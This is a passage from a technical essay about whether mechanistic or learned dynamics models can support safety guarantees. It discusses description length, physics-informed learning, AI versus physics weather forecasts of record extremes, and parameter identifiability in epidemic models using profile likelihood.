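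A list of 1,000 values with eight binary digits each needs an $\alpha$ with about 2,400 decimal digits. Boué says that this involves no learning and that nobody should expect the function to predict anything. An $\alpha$ that stores ten weekly case counts can't be used to predict the eleventh, because the digits after those ten counts are arbitrary.

### What to count instead

These examples show that parameter count alone is a poor measure of how hard a model is to learn. They don't show that the SIR model is hard to learn, because $R_0$ differs from $\omega$ and $\alpha$ in ways anyone can check before collecting data.

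One difference is how smoothly the predictions change with the parameter. An error of 10% in $R_0$ shifts every probability in the table by at most about 0.025. With twenty points, the sine classifier may need an $\omega$ near $10^{20}\pi$, and adding $10\pi$, a change of about one part in $10^{19}$, flips the label at 0.1. When predictions change slowly with the parameter, a narrow interval for the parameter means a narrow range of behaviour. A parameter count is informative only if this holds, and it does not hold for every mechanistic model. The equations for a chaotic system can have only three constants, and tiny changes in their values can still lead to large differences in the predictions a month later.

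Boué recommends measuring a model's description length, the number of digits needed to write it down. Suppose a modeller initially believes that $R_0$ lies between 0.5 and 10. Specifying it to within 10% means choosing one of about 15 distinguishable values, which takes four binary digits. Boué's $\alpha$ takes eight for every data point, so the model is as long as the data. Under the minimum description length principle, the best model is the one that minimises its own length plus the length of the data when encoded using it. Although $R_0$ and $\alpha$ are each one parameter, $R_0$ adds very little to this total, while using $\alpha$ to encode the data doesn't shorten it.

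Counting parameters also misleads in the opposite direction, since models with far more parameters than data points often predict well. *Is Ockham's razor losing its edge?* (Dubova, Chandramouli and colleagues, 2025) illustrates this with data from a polynomial of degree 3. A fit of degree 3 predicts well and a fit of degree 20 predicts badly, but a fit of degree 1,000 predicts well again. This rise and then fall in error as parameters are added is called double descent. A common explanation is that when a great many curves pass through the data, the fitting procedure tends to pick a smooth one. Large neural networks seem to benefit in the same way.

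This is a serious objection to parameter counting for prediction, but a weaker one for guarantees, because a guarantee has to hold for every model in the uncertainty set and the fitting procedure picks only one. Infinitely many polynomials of degree 1,000 pass through 20 data points, and they can take any value between the points. The fitting procedure tends to pick a smooth curve, but that removes none of the others from the set. Removing them would require a reason to believe that the true curve is smooth, and the guarantee would then depend on that belief. Dubova and colleagues also list as an open question how well models with many parameters generalise to entirely new settings, where a safety proof is most likely to be needed.

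### Physics as a constraint on a network

If assumptions matter more than the number of parameters, adding a correct assumption to a large network should help even though the network stays the same size. *Physics-informed learning under mixing* (Scampicchio, Toso and colleagues, 2025) proves a result of this kind for a system whose next state is an unknown function $f_\star$ of the current state, plus random noise. A learner fits a function $f$ to $T$ steps of one trajectory, with a penalty that grows as $f$ departs from a known physical law, written as a linear differential equation $\mathscr{D}(f) = 0$. The physics is "aligned" if the true function nearly satisfies the law, so that $\Psi(f_\star)$, the squared size of $\mathscr{D}(f_\star)$, is close to zero.

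Once $T$ is large enough, the average squared error of the learned function is at most

$$C_{\text{slow}} \frac{\Psi(f_\star)^{k}}{T^{d}} + C_{\text{fast}} \frac{\sigma^2}{T}, \qquad d = \frac{2s}{2s + d_X} < 1.$$

Here $\sigma^2$ measures the noise, $k$ is a positive power, $d_X$ is the number of state variables, and $s$ is the number of derivatives the function is assumed to have. Without the physics penalty, nothing shrinks the slow term, and it eventually dominates the error. With aligned physics, this term nearly vanishes and the error falls in proportion to $1/T$, the usual rate for models with a small, fixed number of parameters.

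The difference between the "slow" and "fast" rates is smaller than their names suggest. The theorem requires $s$ to be at least twice $d_X$, so $d$ is never below 0.8. At that value, cutting the error to a hundredth takes about 316 times as much data, compared with 100 times at the fast rate. Assuming a very smooth function already prevents most of the slowdown that comes from having too much to learn.

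Scampicchio and colleagues also simulated a unicycle robot, in which the physical law is that the wheel never slips sideways. They trained the same kind of network, with two hidden layers of 64 units, with and without a penalty for sideways motion, and repeated the comparison on 20 random data sets. The penalty didn't change the number of weights in the network. The error fell as $T^{-0.681}$ without the penalty and as $T^{-1.086}$ with it, so ten times the data reduced the error about fivefold without the penalty and twelvefold with it. Neither exponent quite matches the theory, but the error clearly fell faster with the penalty.

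This is good evidence that correct physics makes learning faster, but it doesn't provide a confidence set. The bound covers the average error on trajectories like those in the training data, and a controller searching for unusual states may leave that range. The theorem also assumes that the true function belongs to the family the learner searches. If the physics is badly aligned, $\Psi(f_\star)$ is large and the slow term matters again. The simulated unicycle obeyed the law perfectly because it was programmed to, but a real wheel on a wet floor might not.

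### The case against preferring simple models

Dubova and colleagues argue that scientists should stop treating simplicity as a general guide. They distinguish two kinds of simplicity. A model is simple by constraints if it can accommodate only a few patterns of data, and simple by components if it contains few causes, variables or mechanisms. Quantum electrodynamics has many theoretical components but makes extremely precise predictions, so it is complex by components and simple by constraints. A safety guarantee benefits directly from constraints but not from having few components, although a model with few components is easier to audit.

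Their main objection is that constraints based on wrong assumptions leave a model unable to describe the process that produced the data, whatever its parameter values. In one of their examples, the estimated relation between the price of a LEGO set and the minimum age printed on the box can be positive, negative or absent, depending on whether the model also includes variables such as the number and weight of the pieces. Simple models of brain activity can likewise indicate oscillations when the activity is only changing slowly in space and time. In a computer simulation they also describe, scientists who used wrong models to choose experiments ended up with worse theories than scientists who chose experiments at random.

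They see little evidence that complex models beat those that use a few important variables at predicting reoffending or how the lives of disadvantaged families will turn out. They suggest alternating between the two kinds of model, first fitting a flexible one when little is known and then compressing the result into a simpler one.

A wrong model is more damaging to a guarantee than to prediction or understanding, where it can still be useful. The width of a likelihood-ratio region shrinks as $1/\sqrt{n}$ whether or not the equations are right, so more data can make a modeller more confident in a region that excludes every accurate description of the system.

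Loosening a constraint reduces this danger but increases the uncertainty. Suppose the modeller doubts uniform mixing and replaces $S/N$ in the formula with $(S/N)^a$, where $a = 1$ gives back the SIR model. The modeller must now estimate both $R_0$ and $a$. If the true value of $a$ is 1, data from one large outbreak determine it only to within about 0.2, and the uncertainty about $R_0$ grows from 10% to nearly 20%, even with the one-parameter threshold. This is mostly because a higher $R_0$ with a higher $a$ produces much the same outbreak. The extra parameter protects against error in towns where infections slow down somewhat faster or more slowly than the SIR formula implies. It helps little if the town is really two separate villages, because no value of $a$ can represent which village the infectious people live in.

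## Experiments comparing mechanistic and learned dynamics

So far the case for few parameters has relied on calculations that assume the equations are true. Researchers have also compared mechanistic and learned models directly, mostly in simulation and more recently on real weather. They usually report average accuracy or whether a controller succeeded. A guarantee depends on the worst case, so a model can do better in these comparisons and still be a poor basis for a proof.

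### Learning to control a system from little data

Kaiser, Kutz and Brunton (2017) made an early comparison, now mainly of historical interest, in *Sparse identification of nonlinear dynamics for model predictive control*. Their method, SINDy, builds equations by picking a few terms from a long list of candidates. They compared the resulting model with a neural network and a simple linear model, using the same controller for all three. The controller simulates a short way ahead, chooses the best sequence of inputs, applies only the first and then starts again.

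SINDy needed 14 noise-free measurements to control a simulated population of predators and prey better than the best neural network, which had trained on 1,000. SINDy also controlled a simulated F-8 fighter aircraft better after training on 10,000 measurements than the neural network did after training on 250,000.

Noise makes the results harder to interpret. In the predator–prey system, noise half as large as the natural variation raised the number of measurements needed from 14 to about 200. For the Lorenz system, a chaotic model of convection, Kaiser and colleagues report nearly optimal control after eight noisy measurements. But for each length, they generated 50 noisy data sets and tested only the model that predicted best. An engineer has one data set and can't make that selection. A 95% confidence region has to contain the true parameters for 95% of possible data sets, including many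 that would give worse models.

Their HIV example is a good test of parameter counting. The simulated patient has five kinds of immune cell, and the controller decides when to give drugs. SINDy started with 420 candidate coefficients and kept 16, while the network had only 43 parameters. SINDy learned from one simulated treatment history, and its controller brought the infection under control. The network learned from 32 histories, but its controller gave the drugs continuously and never established a lasting immune response. Larger networks and data from about 600 starting conditions didn't help much. However, a linear model with 2,500 coefficients and no mechanism did almost as well as SINDy after learning from a single history. It used the last ten measurements instead of only the latest one.

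These tests favoured SINDy because all the simulated systems obeyed short polynomial equations, which its search is suited to finding. When Kaiser and colleagues hid two of the five cell types, SINDy estimated the death rate of infected cells as 0.90 instead of 0.20, probably because the hidden cells also kill infected cells. The controller still worked because it took a new measurement every week and could adjust, but a proof that used 0.90 as the true death rate would not be corrected by new measurements.

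El Asri, Sigaud and Thome (2024), in *Physics-Informed Model and Hybrid Planning for Efficient Dyna-Style Reinforcement Learning*, tested a more realistic case, in which the equations were incomplete. They added friction to six simulated balancing and swinging tasks, then gave their system the frictionless equations plus a small network to learn the rest. They compared it with TD-MPC, which learns its model entirely from data, and TD3, which learns to act without a model. The table shows how many thousands of samples each method needed to reach 90% of its own best performance.

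| Task | Physics plus learned correction | Learned model (TD-MPC) | No model (TD3) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pendulum | 2 | 26 | 86 |
| Pendulum, starting from hanging | 5 | 28 | 57 |
| Pole balanced on a cart | 5 | 23 | 108 |
| Pole on a cart, starting from hanging | 5 | 76 | 27 |
| Two-link pendulum | 5 | 10 | 233 |
| Two-link pendulum, both joints powered | 15 | 135 | 500 |

Using physics equations reduced the data needed by a factor of 2 to 15 compared with the learned model. Comparing the amount of data needed can make a method that stops improving early look better than it is. TD3 needed 27,000 samples to swing up the pole on the cart, but its best score was 354, compared with 453 for the physics-based system. The systems also differ in how they learn to act, so the equations don't explain the whole gap. El Asri and colleagues therefore replaced the physics-based model in their system with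 a purely learned one, and the system performed much worse.

The most useful finding for a safety guarantee is that, in the pendulum swing-up task, a controller using a learned model could get as much reward as one using the physics-based model, and the learned model could still predict badly in states missing from its training data. Reward depends only on the states a controller visits, but a proof has to cover every state it might enter, so a good record in operation is weak evidence that the model is accurate enough for a proof.

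Engineers have since applied sparse equations to harder systems. *WSINDy for Model Predictive Control with Applications to Fusion, Drones, and Chaos* (2026) cites 2025 work on the air system of a diesel engine and on collision avoidance for multirotor drones. The 2025 unicycle simulations by Scampicchio and colleagues are a cleaner test of the effect of adding physics, because they used the same network with and without a no-slip penalty. The error fell faster with the penalty.

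### Record-breaking weather

Weather forecasting provides a much larger test on a real system. Physics-based forecasts solve equations for the motion and heating of the air. They are mechanistic, but their state contains millions of numbers, so the comparison is not between a model with two parameters and one with a million. The learned models are neural networks trained on decades of past weather.

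In *Physics-based models outperform AI weather forecasts of record-breaking extremes*, Zhang, Fischer and colleagues (2026) compared three learned models, GraphCast, Pangu-Weather and Fuxi, with HRES, the high-resolution physics model of the European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts. They found 162,751 heat records, 32,991 cold records and 53,345 wind records in 2020, counting a value as a record if it broke the local 1979–2017 record for that calendar month.

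Over all the weather of 2020, the learned models mostly had smaller errors than HRES. On record-breaking values alone, HRES did better at almost every forecast length, and by the largest margin in short-range forecasts. Both results are possible because records are rare. In the 2020 temperature data used in *Towards Fair Comparisons of AI- and Physics-Based Weather Models for Extreme Events* (Biegert, Allen and colleagues, 2026), about one value in 700 was a monthly heat record. If a model with a root mean square error of 1.5 degrees were instead wrong by 5 degrees on every heat record, its overall error would rise only to about 1.51 degrees.

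The learned models' errors also grew almost in proportion to the margin by which the weather broke the record. Zhang and colleagues compare this to a soft cap on what the models can predict. HRES had this problem only mildly for heat and wind, and hardly at all for cold. If a network forecasting the epidemic behaved this way after training on outbreaks that peaked at 150 infectious people, it would predict too low a peak for an outbreak heading towards 300, and so could miss a breach of the limit of 250.

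The learned models also tended to fail on the same events, perhaps because they shared training data. An engineer who treated three such models as an uncertainty set would therefore get less protection than from three models that failed independently.

### Replies from 2026

Critics of this comparison argue that it tested the learned models on the wrong kind of forecast. All three produce a single number. GraphCast is trained to minimise squared error, which rewards predicting the average outcome. Suppose tomorrow has an 80% chance of reaching 35 degrees and a 20% chance of reaching 42. The best forecast by squared error is 36.4, even for a model that has learned both probabilities perfectly. Pangu-Weather and Fuxi are trained on absolute error, which rewards predicting the median, here 35, so their forecast would not reflect the chance of 42 at all. A single run of a physics model instead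 simulates one possible day, which will sometimes reach 42 degrees.

Judging forecasts only on days when a record occurred also favours models that predict records too often, a problem statisticians call the forecaster's dilemma. Zhang and colleagues therefore ran a second test on the cases where the forecast itself exceeded the record, and HRES still performed better.

Biegert and colleagues converted each single-value forecast into probabilities for different outcomes, based on what had happened after similar forecasts. A forecast of 36 degrees, for example, can be a useful warning if 42 has often followed it. After this conversion, GraphCast scored better than HRES for every variable, type of record and forecast length they tried. But they fitted the conversion to the same year they used for scoring, so the result shows how informative the forecasts could be, not how well they would have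 worked at the time. When they fitted it to earlier years for Pangu-Weather and HRES, the ranking mostly held for moderate extremes, but the scores generally fell further short of their potential as the extremes became rarer.

Physics-based and learned weather models also make different types of errors. *Can We Trust Evaluations of AI Weather Forecasts for Extremes?* (2026) finds that for the physics model HRES, false alarms account for 60% of the error score for heat records and 79% for wind. Biegert and colleagues report that missed records dominate the learned models' errors. A false alarm makes a safety bound more cautious than necessary, but a missed extreme can make the bound wrong. In this respect the physics model is the better basis for a guarantee, even where its total score is worse.

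The strongest evidence for learned dynamics comes from Wessel, Spuler and colleagues (2026), in *Probabilistic AI models outperform numerical weather prediction models on record breaking heat*. They compared ensembles rather than single forecasts. An ensemble is a set of forecasts, here 50 or more, meant to show the range of possible weather. They tested two learned ensembles, WeatherGen and WeatherNext2, against the European Centre's physics ensemble on land temperatures in 2022. They also tested a version of the physics ensemble with a simple statistical correction, which has six coefficients for each place and forecast length.

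| Ensemble | Heat records above every forecast in the ensemble | Records observed for each one expected, three days ahead |
|---|---|---|
| Physics | 39–45% | 1.48 |
| Physics, corrected | 9–16% | 0.72 |
| WeatherGen | 11–21% | 0.94–0.96 |
| WeatherNext2 | 9–17% | 0.97 |

The physics ensemble's range was too narrow, particularly at the hot end. Twelve hours before London's record heat of 19 July 2022, all 50 of the ensemble's forecasts were still too low. The correction widened the range enough to catch most records, but the corrected ensemble then predicted too many. On a standard score for the probability of a record three days ahead, WeatherNext2 improved on the uncorrected physics ensemble by 24%, WeatherGen by 21% and the corrected ensemble by 14%. The advantage varied by region, and WeatherGen's nearly disappeared for records in Australia.

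The learned models clearly did better, but they don't provide a bound. If a power company treated the hottest forecast in WeatherNext2's ensemble as the highest temperature its equipment must survive, between 9% and 17% of heat records would exceed that limit. At individual weather stations, about half of all records exceeded every forecast from the learned ensembles, compared with 62–63% for the physics ensemble. Some misses are unavoidable, because even with 50 perfectly realistic forecasts, the actual temperature should exceed all of them about one time in 51, and records are especially likely to be among those cases.

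The calibration in the last column is closer to what a probabilistic guarantee requires. For WeatherNext2, the expected number of records was within about 3% of the actual number. But both numbers are totals over the world's land area for a year. The forecast probabilities could be too high in one region and too low in another and still give the right total, so the figure doesn't bound the risk at a particular power station.

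Wessel and colleagues also found that the result depended on which data they treated as the truth. Nobody measures the temperature in every grid cell, so researchers use reconstructions that combine observations with a physics model. Two standard reconstructions contained 622,799 and 795,818 heat records for 2022, with only 317,268 in common. The learned ensembles did clearly better on one reconstruction, had mixed results on the other, and did better again when compared with station measurements. *Beyond the record* (2026) attributes most of the disagreement between the same two reconstructions to differences in their long-term climates rather than to the weather of 2022. Researchers can't measure precisely how often a bound would have failed unless they agree on which extremes happened.

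The learned models also depend on physics. They train on these reconstructions, and most still start each forecast from an estimate of current conditions produced partly with a physics model. KIT (2026), the German university where Zhang works, suggests adding simulated extremes to the training data and building hybrid models. If the simulations come from a physics model, the network will also learn that model's mistakes.

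### Extremes that no training data contain

Weather that breaks a local record may still resemble events in a learned model's training data. Temperatures that would break London's record are common in Seville, so a network trained on global data has examples of such heat. Zhang and colleagues note that GraphCast predicted Dubai's unprecedented rainfall of 2024 well, possibly because similar storms had occurred elsewhere. In a talk in May 2026, they pointed out that learned models also forecast the 2021 North American winter storm well but did worse than HRES on that year's heatwave in the Pacific Northwest. Such individual events are poor evidence of how well models extrapolate, because nobody knows how closely each one resembles something in the training data.

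A better test is to remove the strongest events from the training data and retrain the model. Sun and colleagues (2025) did this to study tropical cyclones stronger than any the model had trained on. Citing earlier cyclone studies, Zhang and colleagues report that learned models forecast a storm's track better than physics-based models do, but tend to underestimate the intensity of the strongest storms. A guarantee about a sea wall could therefore be wrong even when the track forecast is excellent, because it depends on a bound on the storm's strength.

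Wessel and colleagues' results don't rule out this kind of failure. They tested only temperature, in a single year, and temperature varies smoothly, which makes it easier to forecast than extreme rain. They say learned models may still have trouble beyond their training data, although the models forecast record heat no worse than the physics ensemble did. That result is enough reason for a forecaster to use the models, but a proof would need a limit on how badly they could fail in weather that hasn't happened yet, which scores on past weather can't provide.

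### Accurate predictions without the mechanism

A model can also predict accurately without representing the mechanism. Keyon Vafa and colleagues (2025) trained a network that predicted planetary orbits well but did not recover Newton's law of gravitation. MIT's article on the research, *Can large language models figure out the real world?* (2025), compares the problem to the difference between Kepler and Newton. Kepler's and Newton's laws could both predict where a planet would appear, but only Newton's also applied to cannonballs and tides.

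In another test, using the board game Othello, the models accurately predicted which moves were legal but were poor at working out the arrangement of pieces on the board. They did better on very simple systems, such as an object moving along a short line, and worse as the number of possible positions grew. Vafa emphasises that the question was whether models had so far moved from prediction to understanding, not whether they ever could.

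Whether this matters for a guarantee depends on what the guarantee covers. A proof about only the legal moves doesn't need the whole board. In the epidemic, a network might predict next week's new cases well without tracking how many people are still susceptible. That could be enough for ordering next week's tests, but not for proving that a vaccination plan keeps the number of infectious people below 250, because vaccination directly changes the number of susceptible people. In the SIR equations, moving 200 people from $S$ to $R$ immediately lowers the infection rate $\beta S I/1000$. A network trained on past outbreaks without vaccination may not have learned to make the same adjustment.

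### Systems without good equations

Learned dynamics have the clearest advantage where nobody can write good equations. When a robot pushes a box across a table, the motion depends on how the box's weight is spread over many tiny points of contact, which the robot can't see. The equations for rigid bodies and friction are well known, but small errors about where two surfaces touch can change whether the box slides, turns or tips. El Asri and colleagues cite earlier work that added neural networks to physical models for pushing, bouncing and throwing objects. Kaiser and colleagues also concede that a network may do better when the form of the equations changes between regions of the state space.

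In such cases, a proof based on a simple friction law may not apply to the real box, however few parameters the law has. An engineer could train a network on thousands of pushes and measure how often its error exceeds a chosen limit. This would give a defensible failure rate for new pushes drawn from the same range of boxes, surfaces and speeds. The rate would not apply if a controller pushed harder than in any of the tests to finish faster.

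## Whether the data can determine the parameters

Even when the equations are good, the data may not contain enough information to determine their constants. The earlier estimate that one large outbreak determines $R_0$ to within about 10% assumed that the health authority counted every infection and that nobody was immune at the start. If many infections go unreported and nobody knows how many residents are already immune, even a perfect record of reported cases can't determine $\beta$.

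A parameter is structurally identifiable if perfect data, recorded continuously and without noise, would determine it uniquely. Write $y(t;\theta)$ for the measurements that the parameters $\theta$ would produce. In the definition given by Wieland, Hauber and colleagues (2021), in *On structural and practical identifiability*, the parameter $\theta_i$ is structurally identifiable if

$$y(t;\theta) = y(t;\theta') \ \text{ for all } t \quad \Rightarrow \quad \theta_i = \theta'_i.$$

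If a parameter fails this condition, more data of the same kind will never determine it. Only a new kind of measurement, or outside knowledge, can help.

Practical identifiability depends on the data as well as the equations. Wieland and colleagues require that the finite, noisy data available give the parameter a finite confidence interval. A structurally identifiable parameter can fail this test, in which case enough additional data of the same kind will make it practically identifiable.

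In an intermediate case, perfect data narrow a parameter down to finitely many values, which *A Tutorial on Symbolic Structural Identifiability Analysis of ODE Models in Julia* (Alsammani, 2026) calls local identifiability. This happens, for example, when two rates in a model can swap places without changing the output. A guarantee must then hold for every one of those values, and a fitting program that stops at the first good fit will miss the others.

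### Reported cases and true infections

The SIR equations show how a structural failure arises. In a large population, chance matters little once an outbreak is under way, so we can follow the susceptible share $s$ and the infectious share $i$ with ordinary differential equations:

$$s' = -\beta s i, \qquad i' = \beta s i - \gamma i, \qquad y = K i.$$

The dash means a rate of change, and $y$ is the number of infectious people the authority knows about. In the town of 1,000, $K$ is 1,000 if the authority knows about all the infectious people and 500 if it knows about half. The five unknowns are $\beta$, $\gamma$, $K$, $s(0)$ and $i(0)$.

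Because $y$ is proportional to $i$, both grow at the same relative rate:

$$\frac{y'}{y} = \beta s - \gamma.$$

The right-hand side changes at the rate $\beta s' = -\beta s \cdot \beta i$. The growth equation gives $\beta s = y'/y + \gamma$, and $i = y/K$, so

$$\left(\frac{y'}{y}\right)' = -\frac{\beta}{K}\,y' - \frac{\beta\gamma}{K}\,y.$$

This equation no longer contains $s$ or $i$. A perfect curve of known cases gives $y$, $y'$ and the left-hand side at every moment, so two moments are enough to solve for $\beta/K$ and $\beta\gamma/K$. Dividing the second by the first gives $\gamma$. The growth rate at the start then gives $\beta s(0)$, and the first count gives $K i(0)$.

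That makes four known quantities for five unknowns. If we double $\beta$ and $K$ and halve $s(0)$ and $i(0)$, the four quantities and the entire curve of known cases stay the same. *Identifiability and Observability Analysis for Epidemiological Models* (Kubik, Ivorra and colleagues, 2025) reports the same four combinations. The survey *Observability, Identifiability and Epidemiology* (2020) calls it surprising that so few people had studied the question for such a widely used model.

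Here are two towns of 1,000 with identical records of known cases:

| | Town A | Town B |
|---|---|---|
| $\beta$ | 3 | 6 |
| $\gamma$ | 1 | 1 |
| Share of infectious people the authority knows about | half | all |
| Susceptible at the start | 980 | 490 |
| Infectious at the start | 20 | 10 |
| Immune at the start | 0 | 500 |
| Peak number of known cases | 154 | 154 |
| Peak number of infectious people | 307 | 154 |

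Town A exceeds the limit of 250 infectious people, while Town B stays well below it. An authority that sees only known cases can't tell which town it is in, even after the outbreak is over.

It can still predict known cases. Kubik and colleagues rewrite the model in terms of $X = \beta s$ and $Y = K i$, which gives

$$X' = -\frac{\beta}{K} X Y, \qquad Y' = Y(X - \gamma).$$

The data determine every constant and starting value in these two equations, so they also determine all future known cases. If the known cases are hospital patients, not knowing $\beta$ doesn't matter for a safety specification that limits occupied beds, but it matters a great deal for one that limits true infections.

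A model that forecasts known cases perfectly can still be unable to forecast them under a new policy. Suppose the authority has 200 doses of vaccine to give on the first day. If it gives them to residents at random, a fifth of the susceptible people in each town become immune, so $\beta s$ falls by a fifth in both and the two records of known cases remain identical. If it uses antibody tests to give every dose to a susceptible person, it immunises about a fifth of the susceptible people in Town A and two fifths in Town B. Known cases then peak at 92 in Town A and 41 in Town B.

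A parameter that fails the structural test can still be bounded. In this example $s(0) + i(0)$ can't exceed 1, which requires $\beta \ge 3$, and the authority can't know about more infectious people than there are, which requires $\beta \le 6$. The true peak must lie between 154 and 307, so a verifier could certify a limit of 310 without learning $\beta$. To certify a limit of 250 in Town B, it would need to know the initial susceptible share, perhaps from an antibody survey. Since $\beta s(0) = 2.94$, a share of $s(0) = 0.49$ gives $\beta = 6$.

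Wieland and colleagues describe fixing one of the unknowns at a plausible value as the simplest repair, but warn that it usually loses information about scale and can limit what the model predicts. The danger is greater when the model supports a guarantee. If the authority in Town A assumes that it knows about every case, the equations fit perfectly and every parameter is identifiable, but the calculated peak is 154 when the real one is 307.

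A small change to the equations can also change whether the data determine the parameters. Kubik and colleagues prove that if immunity wanes, so that recovered people become susceptible again at a rate $\mu$, noise-free case reports determine everything, including the share of infections reported. The number of people losing immunity depends on $1 - s - i$, so halving $s$ and $i$ now changes the curve. But when immunity lasts for years, this effect is tiny during one outbreak, and the proof doesn't cover noisy data.

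A more complicated measurement, however, can leave the problem much the same. *Structural functional identifiability of unknown differential equation observation maps* (2026) replaces $K i$ with an unknown function $h(i)$, which could represent, for example, the amount of virus measured in wastewater. As long as the slope of $h$ is never zero, the only remaining ambiguity is again a scale factor.

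### Testing larger models

The derivation above eliminated the unmeasured quantities by hand. Programs based on differential algebra do this for larger models, producing equations that contain only the measurements, their derivatives and combinations of parameters. Alsammani gives DAISY, COMBOS and the global test in the open-source package StructuralIdentifiability.jl as examples.

Other methods expand the measurements as a Taylor series in time. For the epidemic, the first two coefficients are $K i(0)$ and $K i(0)\,[\beta s(0) - \gamma]$. The methods then check whether enough coefficients are independent to solve for the unknowns. Here only four are independent, no matter how many terms the series includes. GenSSI, STRIKE-GOLDD and SIAN all use Taylor series, although SIAN combines them with differential algebra.

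These programs can handle models of useful size. Chis, Banga and Balsa-Canto (2014), in *Sloppy models can be identifiable*, used GenSSI on models with up to 28 equations and 48 parameters, and found every parameter at least locally identifiable. They chose models whose predictions hardly depend on some combinations of parameters, so weak dependence doesn't imply structural non-identifiability. But for the largest model they made the generous assumption that experimenters could measure all 28 state variables. Wieland and colleagues describe another method that, within minutes, found two groups of non-identifiable parameters in a model with 21 states and 75 parameters and rewrote the model without them. They no longer consider structural identifiability a bottleneck, though they say models with few measured states can still be difficult.

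Alsammani points out that the standard analysis treats the initial state as unknown, and that its results hold for almost every initial state but not necessarily for special ones. When an epidemic of a new disease starts, nobody is immune, so $s(0) + i(0) = 1$. With this special initial state, the case record determines $\beta$, although the standard analysis would classify it as non-identifiable.

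*Observable functions of rational ODE models and how to find them* (2026) describes an addition to StructuralIdentifiability.jl that finds which functions of the states and parameters the data determine, such as $\beta s$ and $K i$ in the epidemic. This is useful for a safety argument because the specification may need only one of these functions. The addition relies on random numbers and may return a wrong answer, but the user can make the probability of this as small as desired.

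### Three weeks of an outbreak

Suppose the authority knows about every infectious person and knows that everyone except the first case is initially susceptible. Both $\beta$ and $\gamma$ are then structurally identifiable, and Kubik and colleagues prove that a perfect record over any interval, however short, is enough to determine them. Real early data are much less informative, because at first the epidemic grows at a rate close to $\beta - \gamma$, and many pairs of values have the same difference.

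| $\beta$ | $\gamma$ | $R_0$ | Infectious after three weeks | Approximate peak |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.2 | 0.2 | 6 | 19.6 | 535 |
| 2 | 1 | 2 | 18.7 | 153 |
| 3 | 2 | 1.5 | 17.3 | 63 |

After three weeks the counts differ by little more than two people, although the peaks range from 63 to 535. If the counts are uncertain by a few people, they can't exclude $\gamma = 0$, a disease from which nobody recovers. So these data give no positive lower bound on $\gamma$, and a verifier using only these data could not certify the limit of 250. A few more weeks of counts would distinguish the three cases, but by then the outbreak might have passed the limit.

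### The profile likelihood

The standard way to detect both kinds of failure in real data comes from Raue, Kreutz and colleagues, in *Structural and practical identifiability analysis of partially observed dynamical models* (2009). Let $\chi^2(\theta)$ be the sum of squared differences between the data and the model's predictions, each divided by the variance of its measurement error. With normally distributed errors this is $-2\ell(\theta)$ plus a constant, so a low $\chi^2$ means a high likelihood. The procedure for a parameter $\theta_i$ is:

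1. Fit all the parameters and record the lowest value, $\chi^2(\hat\theta)$.
2. Fix $\theta_i$ at a value slightly away from its best estimate.
3. Refit all the other parameters and record the new minimum.
4. Move $\theta_i$ further and repeat, in both directions.

The resulting curve is the profile likelihood,

$$\chi^2_{\text{PL}}(\theta_i) = \min_{\theta_j,\ j \ne i} \chi^2(\theta).$$

As with the likelihood-ratio region, the confidence interval contains every value of $\theta_i$ at which this curve exceeds $\chi^2(\hat\theta)$ by no more than a threshold. The threshold is again 3.84 for one parameter and 95% confidence.

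The other parameters must be refitted because they may compensate for a change in $\theta_i$. In the reporting example, fixing $\beta$ at 4 makes the best $K$ about 667 and the best $s(0)$ 0.735, and the fit is as good as before. The profile of $\beta$ is therefore flat from 3 to 6. Without the population limits, it would stay flat indefinitely and the interval would be unbounded. A completely flat profile indicates structural non-identifiability, and how the other parameters change along it shows which combination the data determine. If the profile has a minimum but levels off below the threshold, the parameter is structurally identifiable but practically non-identifiable.

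Raue and colleagues applied the method to STAT, a protein that carries signals in cells. After a hormone activates the cell's receptors, STAT molecules gain a phosphate group, form pairs, enter the nucleus and later return. The model has seven unknowns, and the experimenters measured two quantities, both in arbitrary units. Four unknowns had flat profiles: a pairing rate, the initial amount of STAT and two measurement scales. As in the epidemic, the data contained no absolute quantity, so only products of these unknowns were identifiable.

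The data also failed to determine the rate at which pairs enter the nucleus, but in a different way. The best estimate was about 0.32 and the lower limit at 68% confidence was 0.07, but there was no upper limit. The older method, which assumes that $\chi^2$ is a parabola with the curvature it has at the best fit, gave an upper limit of 1.4. A verifier using that limit would have left out import rates that the measurements allow. As the import rate increased along its profile, the model's predictions of the measured quantities stayed within the measurement errors, but the predicted amounts of single and paired STAT moved far in opposite directions.

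These trajectories also showed which measurements would help. Raue and colleagues simulated adding measurements of the initial STAT concentration, to within 10%, and of the fraction of phosphorylated STAT that was paired after 20 minutes. All seven parameters became structurally identifiable and the import rate gained an upper limit, but the pairing rate remained practically non-identifiable. *Optimal experiment design for practical parameter identifiability and model discrimination* (2025) turns this approach into an optimisation problem, in which the best experiment gives the narrowest 95% profile intervals.

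### Disagreement about the definition

*A Systematic Computational Framework for Practical Identifiability Analysis in Mathematical Models* (2025) notes that no definition of practical identifiability is universally accepted, and proposes that all parameters are practically identifiable exactly when the Fisher information matrix is invertible. This matrix measures the curvature at the best fit and takes much less computation than a set of profiles. Wieland and colleagues had already objected that such measures mislead in nonlinear models. For example, the profile for the import rate of STAT curves near the best fit but then levels off, which the curvature at the best fit does not reveal. *Parameter Identifiability beyond the Fisher Information Approximation in Data-Driven Modeling* (2026) describes the profile definition as generally global, meaning that it also accounts for parameter values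 far from the best fit.

For a guarantee, the profile is the better choice, since the worst model in the uncertainty set may be far from the best fit. But even a finite interval can be too wide to be useful. An import rate known only to lie between 0.07 and a million would be practically identifiable under Wieland and colleagues' definition. *Practical unidentifiability of a simple vector-borne disease model* observes that the shallowness of a profile is a matter of degree. A verifier needs only the ends of the interval, whether or not the parameter is classed as identifiable.

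Adding a neural network to the equations usually makes the parameters harder to determine. Suppose the infection term is $\beta s i$ multiplied by a correction that a network learns. Halving $\beta$ and doubling the correction leaves the term unchanged, so $\beta$ is no longer structurally identifiable unless something fixes the size of the correction. *Functional and parametric identifiability for universal differential equations* (2025) extends the profile method to such hybrids by refitting the network's weights along with the other parameters. To check whether the data determine the learned function, it trains several networks from different random starting weights and compares the results. Disagreement is good evidence that the data don't determine the function, but agreement is weaker evidence that they do, because the networks may all be biased toward smooth functions when the true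 function isn't smooth.

### Profiling a prediction

Since a guarantee concerns behaviour, we can apply the same idea directly to a prediction. Kreutz, Raue and Timmer (2011), in *Likelihood based observability analysis and confidence intervals for predictions of dynamic models*, fix the value of the prediction, $F(\theta) = z$, and find the best fit among all parameters that produce it:

$$\chi^2_{\text{pred}}(z) = \min_{\theta:\ F(\theta) = z} \chi^2(\theta).$$

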